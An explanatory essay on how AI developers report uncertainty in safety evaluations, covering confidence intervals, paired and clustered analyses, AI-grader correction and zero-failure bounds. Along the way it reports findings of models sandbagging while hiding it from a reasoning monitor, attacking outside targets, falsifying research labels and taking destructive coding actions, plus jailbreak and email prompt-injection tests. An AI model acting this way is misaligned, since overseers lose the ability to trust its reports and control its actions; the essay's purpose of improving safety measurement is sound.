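Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI assembled fixed sets of them in biology, violence and cybersecurity, and reports each refusal rate with an interval labelled as 95%. On the cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5% (88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%).

OpenAI doesn't state the number of prompts, but Miller's formula for the standard error can be turned round to estimate it:

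n ≈ 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

where p is the score and h is half the width of the interval. Sol's score gives about 360 prompts, and GPT-6 Sol's score on the same set (79.8%, with an interval from 75.4% to 83.5%) gives about 380. For a simple percentage, then, an interval and a sample size carry much of the same information. The estimate works only if OpenAI treated the prompts as independent and used a standard method, which readers have to assume.

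The intervals also help compare the newer models. OpenAI calls Astra and GPT-6 Sol its most robust models on these tests, yet the smaller GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity prompts (83.8% to 90.5%), well above GPT-6 Sol's rate. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's explanation is that Luna may refuse more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones.

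Attacker models wrote the prompts. For half of them, OpenAI used a held-out attacker, meaning one that had not produced any of Astra's training data, to find out whether Astra's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. But the table that covers all five models combines the results for familiar and unfamiliar attackers into a single score for each category, and a confidence interval on that score would not show how the two differ.

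OpenAI's fullest statistical reporting is in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The company told models to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read their written reasoning. The caption lists 400 questions, three samples per question and 95% Wilson intervals. A second version uses 50 software tasks with three samples each. The card gives all of these details for few of its results.

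Even here, the monitor's detection rate probably rests on far fewer than the stated 400 questions, just as the bowel scan's sensitivity rested on 72 people out of 600. When Astra was told to evade detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged questions. These are questions that a model normally answers correctly but gets wrong when told to underperform. OpenAI reports that sandbagging lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop equivalent to about 64 of the 400 questions. It is also unclear from the captions whether OpenAI counted three answers to one question as three independent observations.

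### Where readers can calculate the interval themselves

An exact count is often as good as an interval. OpenAI compared how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol behave in ordinary work, using 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past use. It had each model redo the final step of each task and used a monitor to flag misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

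OpenAI gives no interval for the 53%, but readers can calculate a rough one from the counts. If the flags were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 69% fewer. On a slightly smaller set of tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags and its predecessor received 66. OpenAI describes this as 36% fewer, and the rough interval runs from 6% to 57% fewer. The improvement is probably real, but it could be very small. A better calculation would account for both models doing the same tasks, but readers would need the number of tasks on which only one of the two models received a flag.

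OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, mentions more than 54,000 tasks and a flag count roughly half the other, but leaves out the two counts, 34 and 73. The uncertainty in the comparison depends almost entirely on these counts, although the number of tasks sounds more impressive. When events are rare, a report should always include the number of events.

Outside testers supply many of the card's exact counts. OpenAI reports several of their findings:

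- The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.
- Apollo Research counted how often models falsified labels in a simulated research project. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100.
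- Irregular, a security company, tried Astra on three sets of attack tasks, and the card gives counts for both models on two of them. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks in one and 9 of 10 in the other, compared with 34 and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Readers can use these figures to judge how strong each result is. Apollo's much smaller sample for Sol gives an interval of about 27% to 46%, which is wide but far above Astra's 0.11% to 0.27%. Irregular's result on 226 tasks is strong evidence of greater skill, but its result on ten tasks is not, since a simple test that ignores the pairing of tasks gives a p-value of about 0.30. If Irregular had left out the sample sizes, the ten-task result, 90% compared with 60%, would have looked like the more impressive of the two.

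OpenAI reports its own counts most completely in the appendix on dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. In one test, OpenAI changed an agent's permissions partway through a task, and the agent adapted properly in 45 of 49 episodes. In another, OpenAI sent each of 100 agents 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. OpenAI gives both the number of agents and the total number of attack emails (16,600), so readers can decide which to treat as the sample size.

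OpenAI also sets its own minimum sample size for some tests of whether a monitor can spot misbehaviour. It treats these results as unreliable if they include fewer than three instances of the behaviour. It doesn't count one apparent improvement by Astra as progress, explaining that the difference arose mostly because the monitor had missed two cases involving the older model.

### Scores that OpenAI compares with a threshold

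OpenAI reports the number of questions for all four tests that inform its High rating in biology. Astra scored above the threshold on three of them when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. OpenAI does this to get an upper limit on the model's ability, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

The exception was a test of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Astra scored 41.36%, or 45.37% with the adjustment, against a threshold of 54%. The unadjusted score corresponds to 44.7 correct answers, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit, though it mentions neither in the text. If each question counts as one observation, the 95% interval around the adjusted score runs from about 36% to 55%, so Astra could be at the threshold. This didn't affect the rating, because OpenAI treated Astra as High anyway.

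GPT-6 Sol came closer to the threshold on a different test. It scored 79.2% on 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, half a question short of the 80% threshold, with a confidence interval of about 67% to 88%. OpenAI again applied the High safeguards. In both cases, as with Anthropic's score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80, the developer had other grounds for caution. The missing interval would matter a great deal if a developer relied on a score just under the threshold to avoid adding safeguards.

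The thresholds are also uncertain. The 54% threshold is the 80th percentile among 19 scientists who took the protocol test, or roughly the fourth-best score. Another 19 scientists would have produced a somewhat different threshold. The threshold for a similar test comes from 12 people. OpenAI discloses these numbers but treats each threshold as fixed when comparing it with a model's score.

Some of OpenAI's newest tests are smaller still. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. OpenAI labels the test exploratory and states both numbers, which work out to only three results per academic on average. In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI also lists the evaluations it used for its capability ratings separately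 from "additional informational assessments", which helps readers see which results need the most statistical support.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is similarly uneven. It gives clear counts for some tests but doesn't explain the "±" in its refusal table. Both companies seem to have the necessary skills, since each reports some results well, but neither applies one standard throughout.

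### What audits of these reports have found

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti compared the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025 with a reporting checklist. The reports, chosen because they were among the most detailed, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers used the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it.

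Each report also contained useful details that the other two lacked, and Reed and colleagues suggested that developers adopt one another's best practices. Their sample can't show what is typical, because it excluded less detailed reports. Yet even among these three, which were some of the most detailed, two gave no confidence intervals for a test on which the third developer had shown that reporting them was practical.

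Kaur (2026) checked nine documents for exact numerators and denominators, which are more basic than confidence intervals, and found both for only one measured outcome. The GPT-6 Astra card reports more of these counts, including 34 flags in 54,218 tasks, 45 successes in 49 episodes and several counts from outside testers. However, it doesn't give both exact numbers for its best-known safety result.

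Sparse statistical reporting predates system cards. Developers take many of their safety tests from published benchmarks, whose creators often leave out the same information. *BetterBench* (Reuel et al., 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report the statistical significance of their results or make those results easy to replicate.

In a much larger survey, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 papers that introduced or used language model benchmarks, all from leading conferences in the field. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The peer reviewers and conference organisers could have asked for the missing statistics, as medical editors do, but in most cases they evidently did not insist.

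## How should the uncertainty of an AI test result be calculated?

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions in a safety test, and model A scores 82% while model B scores 78%. A developer could defend reporting a 95% confidence interval for the 4-point gap of about −4 to +12 points, −1.5 to +9.5, or +2.8 to +5.2. The choice depends on whether the analyst accounts for both models having answered the same questions, how many times they answered each one, and whether the claim is about those 200 questions or about questions like them. A rule that only requires developers to "report an interval" would allow any of the three.

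### From one score to a gap between two

Miller, who treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool, splits a model's score on any one question into two parts:

score = x + e

Here x is the average the model would get if it answered that question many times, and e is the luck of one particular answer. Questions differ in x because some are harder than others. With n independent questions, the variance of the overall score (the square of its standard error) is

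[ variance of x between questions + average variance of e ] / n

A tester with only one answer per question can't separate the two parts, but doesn't need to, because the spread of the question scores already includes both. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √( p(1 − p)/n ), which comes to 2.7 points for model A and 2.9 for model B. If answers can earn partial credit, the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. Miller found that Meta's report on the Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula for partial-credit scores, which tends to make intervals too wide.

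If the two models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.7² + 2.9²), or 4.0 points. That gives the interval from about −4 to +12, so B could easily be the better model. With 2,000 independent questions for each model, the same two scores would give an interval of about +1.5 to +6.5, and the developer could fairly say that A is better.

But A and B answered the same questions, and models tend to find the same questions hard. If B happened to get an easy set, so did A. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the models on each question:

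standard error of the gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' question scores. If r is 0.5, the standard error falls from 4.0 to 2.8 points and the interval narrows to about −1.5 to +9.5. The developer gets this extra precision without running any more tests.

With a correlation of about 0.5, both models might be right on 144 questions and wrong on 24, with A alone right on 20 and B alone right on 12. The evidence about which model is better comes from the 32 questions on which they differ, which split 20 to 12 in A's favor. If A instead got every question right that B did, plus another 8, the scores would still be 82% and 78%, but the split would be 8 to 0, and the interval for the difference would run from about +1.3 to +6.7 percentage points.

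When two models answer the same questions, a reader can't calculate the interval for the gap between their scores from the scores, the number of questions and the interval around each score. The developer would also have to publish the question-level results or the number of questions on which the models disagreed. In a medical trial with separate groups of patients, a reader can calculate the interval for the difference from the two groups' results. Miller suggests reporting the gap, its standard error, its interval and the correlation between the models' results alongside the main scores.

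When a developer has published none of this, the standard error of a single model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the gap between two models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. A correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results is therefore a fair guess. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, a model scoring about 50% would need a lead of about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, and about 8 in a paired one under this rule. The rule can fail for closely related models, such as two versions of the same model, because they may disagree on very few questions.

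System cards contain dozens of comparisons, and some gaps will look significant by chance. If a developer makes 20 comparisons between equal models, about one will look significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for such calculations, re-analysed a public ranking of models. After the correction, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

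### When questions come in groups

Suppose next that the 200 questions are about 20 passages of text, with 10 questions on each. A model that misunderstands a passage may get most of its questions wrong, so the 10 answers carry less information than 10 answers on unrelated topics. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per passage and ρ (rho) is the correlation between scores on questions from the same passage. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, and the interval widens by the square root of the design effect. The table shows what happens to model A's score of 82%.

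| Correlation within a passage (ρ) | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for 82% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 77% to 87% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 138 | 76% to 88% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 71 | 73% to 91% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 70% to 94% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 65% to 99% |

Anthropic's influence operations test used 160 conversations across 16 scenarios. Even a correlation of 0.2 between conversations in the same scenario would reduce the effective sample size by nearly two thirds, to about 57.

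A tester doesn't have to assume a value for ρ, because Miller's clustered standard error takes the correlation from the results. For a gap between two models, the tester subtracts the average difference from each question's difference, adds up the results within each passage, squares each passage's total, and sums the squares. Dividing the square root of that sum by the number of questions gives the standard error. If the models struggle with the same passages, much of the passage effect cancels out. But if the differences still have a correlation of 0.2 within a passage, the paired interval for A's lead widens from [−1.5, +9.5] to about [−5, +13].

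Miller calculated clustered standard errors for results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test provided about as much information as 1,000 independent questions would. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Knowing that a test's questions are grouped is therefore not enough to predict how much the grouping increases the standard error.

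Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing problems from few sources by taking many small tests from larger benchmarks. One benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, consists of school maths problems generated in many variants from templates. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only 10. An analyst who ignored the templates would have calculated 95% confidence intervals of about the same width in both cases, but with 10 templates those intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

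Software tasks were much less alike. The 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, and the correlation within a project was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered methods also fail when there are few groups, because there is too little data to estimate how much groups vary. Qiu tried a method that repeatedly resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier results on the same kind of test and widening the ordinary interval accordingly, which brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests. This worked less well for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, a limitation that matters for safety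 testing because an attacker can often keep trying.

In Apollo Research's test of falsified labels, all 10,000 of Astra's runs used one simulated project. The narrow interval around Astra's rate therefore covers only further runs of that project. Nobody could calculate from those runs how much the rate would vary across other projects.

### Asking the same question again

A developer who can't find more questions can have the models answer the existing ones several times. If a model answers each question K times and the tester averages the results, the luck of individual answers shrinks but the differences between questions remain:

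variance of the score = [ variance of x + (average variance of e) / K ] / n

Miller considers a test whose questions are spread evenly from ones the model always gets wrong to ones it always gets right. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, sampling four reduces it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

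Suppose that half of the variance in the question-by-question differences between models A and B comes from luck and half from the questions. If both models answer all 200 questions ten times and still average 82% and 78%, the paired interval narrows from −1.5 to +9.5 points to about −0.1 to +8.1. A tester who treated each model's 2,000 answers as 2,000 independent questions would instead report +1.5 to +6.5 and conclude that A is better. The tester should average the ten answers to each question first, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. The same applies to OpenAI's sandbagging test, which took three samples per question.

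Asking each question several times is especially useful for comparing similar models. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, random variation in their answers usually adds more uncertainty to the difference between their scores than the choice of questions does. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the variation in answers did.

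Testers can also make a model's answers less random by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how much they vary, but Miller advises against it. At temperature zero, a model may always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40% of the time. Scores then vary more from question to question, and the average can shift too, from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples. A safety test at temperature zero would also measure the model at a setting that many users never encounter.

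### How many questions are enough?

Miller's formula for planning a comparison has the same form as the sample size calculation in a medical trial:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

The question-by-question differences between models A and B have a variance (V) of about 0.16. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (δ) of 0.04, or 4 percentage points, at the 5% significance level, the developer needs about 785 shared questions. With 200 questions, each answered once, the chance is a little under 30%.

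Miller works through a similar case with a 3-point gap, gets 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. But the paper mistakenly uses 1/9 for V. Miller assumes a variance of 1/12 for each model's scores and a correlation of 0.5, which gives a V of 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough. With that correction, Miller's other example still shows how much repetition can help. On a test of 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.

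Most dangerous-capability tests are much smaller than this. OpenAI's two laboratory tests, with 108 and 60 questions, can detect large differences between models but are unlikely to detect moderate ones.

### Small tests need a different formula

The "1.96 standard errors either side" method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that testers should stop using this method for language models when they have fewer than a few hundred observations. Specialised tests, which need experts to write and check the questions, are often that small. Large benchmarks can have the same problem, because developers often report a separate score for each category.

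Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew the model's true score. They drew 100 true scores, spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and generated 200 sets of results for each at four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Then they counted how often each type of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions, even less often. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results thousands of times, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

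If a model gets 19 of 20 questions right, the usual method gives an interval from 85% to 105%. The upper end is impossible and the lower end is too high. If the model gets all 20 right, the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every true score as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 19 out of 20, both give about 76% to 99%.

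They prefer Bayesian methods for comparing models and for grouped questions, because the standard alternatives are either inaccurate for small samples or hard to find in ordinary software. Their main simulations somewhat favour Bayesian methods, because the true scores come from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumes. When they also ran simulations in which that assumption was wrong, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

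Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual method works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that nobody can say in advance exactly how many questions are enough, and that the better methods are about as easy to use and do no worse on large tests. That is a good reason to switch, although switching matters more in some cases than others. For model A's 82% on 200 questions, the usual interval is 76.7% to 87.3% and the Wilson interval is 76.1% to 86.7%. Ignoring the grouping of DROP questions by passage caused a far larger error than the difference between these intervals.

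The choice of formula matters more when a rate is near 0% or 100%, as many safety results are. If a model refuses 198 of 200 harmful requests, the usual method gives an upper limit of 2.4% for the failure rate, and the Wilson method gives 3.6%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a wider set of simulations for tests with 15 to 100 items. The results also supported using the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. For paired comparisons, however, a formula by Bonett and Price performed better than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which had worse coverage in the hardest cases and produced more false positives. The formula adds one to each of the two disagreement counts, so 20 and 12 become 21 and 13, and adds two to the total number of questions. For models A and B, this gives an interval of −1.7 to +9.6 percentage points,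 almost the same as the ordinary paired interval.

Arawjo strongly advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items, and the paper's software reports no statistics below 15 items. The cut-off of 15 is one of the few explicit minimums proposed for AI tests, and Arawjo describes it as only loosely based on the simulations. Specialists still disagree about the best method for small paired tests, so a rule that named one formula would probably date quickly. Requiring developers to state which formula they used would avoid this problem.

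### These questions, or questions like them?

All of these calculations, except the one for Apollo's single project, treat the questions as a sample. Some people object that a benchmark is a fixed list, not a sample, because anybody who repeats the test will use the same 200 questions. On this view, differences in difficulty between questions are not a source of error, and a score is uncertain only because the model might answer differently on another run. A model that always gives the same answers would have an exact score that needs no interval.

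The objection has a sound statistical basis. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from its accuracy on all the questions that could have been in it (generalised accuracy). A single percentage can estimate either, but the two estimates have different confidence intervals.

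For models A and B with ten answers per question, the interval for the difference in generalised accuracy was −0.1 to +8.1. The interval for the difference in benchmark accuracy leaves out the variation between questions, so it is much narrower, about +2.8 to +5.2. A developer could truthfully say both that A is better than B on these 200 questions and that the test doesn't quite establish that A is better on questions of this kind in general.

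Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST's *New Report* summarises the work and illustrates the results for GPQA-Diamond. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n, gave valid intervals for generalised accuracy but much too wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

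Generalised linear mixed models gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy. In the simplest version, the analyst assumes that the odds of a right answer depend on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the AI models' results together. This requires more assumptions than averaging, but analysts can check some of them against the data.

The method can also show a tester whether to spend money on more questions or on more answers to each question. The models averaged about 83% on two of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. When asked the same question again, they were more consistent on the table task than on the logic task, but their scores varied more between questions. A tester who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain more from extra questions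 on the table task and from extra answers to each question on the logic task.

Which accuracy a safety report should use depends on what the result is meant to measure. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats the fixed list of problems as the right target for several purposes, including reporting performance on a published benchmark and comparing two models on the same problems. If the problems stand in for a wider population of tasks, that population is the target. Wang accepts the fixed list in fewer cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions, where learners only have to know those questions, and a set of important unsolved problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems.

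Wang's reply to the objection gives the example of a test with 100 true-or-false questions, on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so B will win by two every time the test is repeated. But a different 100 questions of the same kind would typically change either score by about five, so the result is no reason to expect B to win on new questions.

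Most safety evaluations are meant to show how a model would respond to questions beyond those in the test. A biology test, for example, matters because people misusing the model will not be working from the developer's list of questions. There are exceptions, such as when a developer wants to know whether an update has stopped a particular set of known jailbreaks from working. That set is then the right target, as long as the report claims no more than that.

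Another point in the objection's favour is that developers rarely draw their questions at random, so the "population" is partly imaginary, and its interval doesn't account for kinds of question that nobody thought to include. But this makes the uncertainty about real use larger than the interval suggests, so it doesn't justify reporting a narrower one. If a rule didn't specify the target, a developer could satisfy it by choosing benchmark accuracy, reporting +2.8 to +5.2, and writing as though the result applied in general.

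### When the grader makes mistakes

The formulas also assume that the tester knows which answers are right or which replies are harmful. In many safety evaluations, another AI model judges this, and its mistakes can make the score systematically too high or too low, as well as noisier.

The problem is an old one in medicine, where doctors estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI graders. The tester has people mark a sample of answers, called a calibration set, and compares their marks with the grader's. This gives the grader's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). Then

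corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Model A's raw score of 82% then becomes (0.82 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60, or about 87%. The corrected score also needs a wider interval, because the tester has only estimated the grader's accuracy. If that estimate comes from 100 right and 100 wrong answers marked by people, model A's interval runs from about 74% to 99%, compared with 77% to 87% for the raw score.

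Estimates of rare harms are especially sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a model gives harmful replies 1% of the time. A grader that catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless replies would give a harm rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the true figure, and most of the flagged replies would be harmless.

Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000-question tests with the 90% and 70% grader and a calibration set of 200 answers. For most true scores, the nominal 95% intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true score. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. A larger test makes the uncorrected result worse in one respect, because the interval narrows around the wrong score.

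The correction requires many human-marked answers. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 to get an interval less than 10 points wide, even with an unlimited number of test questions. They also tried seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. None was accurate enough to improve on using the same number of human votes alone. In such cases the developer would do better to drop the AI grader and report the smaller, human-marked sample.

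Arawjo found that an AI grader's uncorrected results aren't trustworthy just because it usually agrees with people, a defense developers sometimes use. For ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when the agreement statistic was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect". For yes-or-no marks, better agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which takes the grader's average over all the answers and adjusts it by the average gap between human and AI marks on a random subset.

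Comparisons go wrong when the grader treats the two models differently. Suppose that models A and B both answer 80% of questions correctly. The grader accepts 95% of A's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, but 92% and 22% of B's, perhaps because B writes less confidently. The raw scores are then 82% for A and 78% for B. On 2,000 questions, the interval for the gap would be +1.5 to +6.5 percentage points, so a developer who followed every other recommendation would report a difference between the models that came entirely from the grader.

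Correcting both scores with a single calibration set assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both models, so it doesn't solve this. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models on biology questions, using graders that were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. With shared calibration, the corrected comparison could rank the wrong model higher with high confidence. In simulations, a large enough difference in grader accuracy between the models made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's accuracy separately for each model and reporting it with an interval. For a system card that compares a new model with its predecessor, this means having people mark a random sample of each model's answers, including ones that the grader did not flag.

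## What does it show when a test finds no failures?

Developers would most like to report a harm rate of zero, but when a test finds no failures, the usual 95% confidence interval has zero width, whether the test had ten trials or ten thousand. Statisticians instead calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a test with no failures would be surprising.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

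(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in 50 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% (5.8% by exact calculation). The bound is about 3% for 100 trials and about 0.3% for 1,000. These approximations divide 3 by the number of trials. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, so its upper bound divides 3.7 by the number of trials instead. A report should therefore say which kind of interval it uses.

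Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In one of their examples, a contrast agent (a substance that makes tissue show up on a scan) had caused no reactions in 167 patients, but the true rate could still have been 1.8%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for samples above 30. The same arithmetic gives the 3% behind the ICH's minimum of 100 patients for a year.

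Some statisticians object to using the bound by itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues for a Bayesian analysis that includes the analyst's prior knowledge, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Starting assumptions that are supposedly neutral also give different bounds. Treating every failure rate as equally likely gives an upper bound of about 3/n, while another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 1.9/n. Including prior knowledge is sound advice for a developer making its own decision. Outside readers may not share the developer's assumptions, but they can apply their own if they know the number of trials.

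*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the bounds can also mislead when people combine them. Suppose a model has no failures in ten categories of harm, with 300 prompts in each. The bound for each category is 1%, so the average of the ten bounds is also 1%. But 3,000 trials without a failure put the average rate below about 0.1%. The averaged bound is about ten times too high because it treats every category as having a 1% failure rate that the test missed by chance.

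### Reading a reported 0%

OpenAI reports a 0% rate for GPT-6 Astra on the planted bait but doesn't state the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the true rate. With 20 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 14%. With 286, the fewest that fit OpenAI's updated figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, it could be as high as about 1%. But if those 286 were roughly ten attempts at each of 29 problems, and Astra always behaved the same way on a given problem, the upper bound would be nearly 10%.

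Rounding can also hide a failure. One failure in 201 trials becomes 0% when rounded to a whole percentage, and one in 2,001 becomes 0.0% when rounded to one decimal place. Writing "0 of 286" makes it clear that there were no failures.

When a test finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate can depend more on what is counted as a trial than on which formula is used. In OpenAI's test of its always-on agents, none of 16,600 attack emails succeeded. Counting each email as a trial gives an upper bound of about 0.02% on the chance that an email succeeds. Counting each of the 100 agents that received them gives an upper bound of 3% on the chance that an agent falls for at least one attack in a similar batch.

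*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for checking AI evaluations, offers a better model for reporting. The researchers tested whether the protocol would wrongly accept any of 20 components with no real signal. It accepted none, and they reported this as an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of wrong acceptance, which passed because they had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand. A finer count of 0 in 54 would have given a more favorable limit of 5.4%, but they treated it as descriptive only. They also said the result does not prove that the evaluator never makes this mistake.

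### How often an unsafe model would pass

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reverses this calculation. Kaur starts with a harm rate rather than a clean result, and calculates how often a model with that rate would pass without a failure. Kaur calls this false certification. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, and APIsec sells security testing for software.

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests. If a model's true harm rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 59% chance (0.999^520) of completing the benchmark with no failures. The table gives Kaur's figures for other rates and for a benchmark of 2,100 questions, the largest of the eight that Kaur examined.

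| True harm rate | Clean pass on 520 prompts | Clean pass on 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Near 0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Existing benchmarks are large enough to detect a model that gives harmful replies once in 100 responses, but far too small to detect one that gives them once in 10,000.

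These figures assume independent prompts, but benchmarks often include families of similarly worded prompts. If each family has ten prompts and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the chance of finding no failures when the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rises from 59% to about 70%. This estimate uses the beta-binomial model, one of the methods Kaur recommends for related prompts.

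### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

The 59% is the chance that an unsafe model passes. It isn't the chance that a model which passed is unsafe, which also depends on what the reader believed before the test. The likelihood ratio connects the two. Kaur compares a less safe model, with harm rate p_u, and a safer one, with rate p_s:

likelihood ratio = [ (1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s) ]^n

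After a clean result, the odds that the model is the less safe one are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the reader has learned nothing from the test.

A reader might think a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful responses is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%. If the two candidate rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would be 0.07 times as likely at the higher rate, and the probability of that rate would fall from 50% to 7%.

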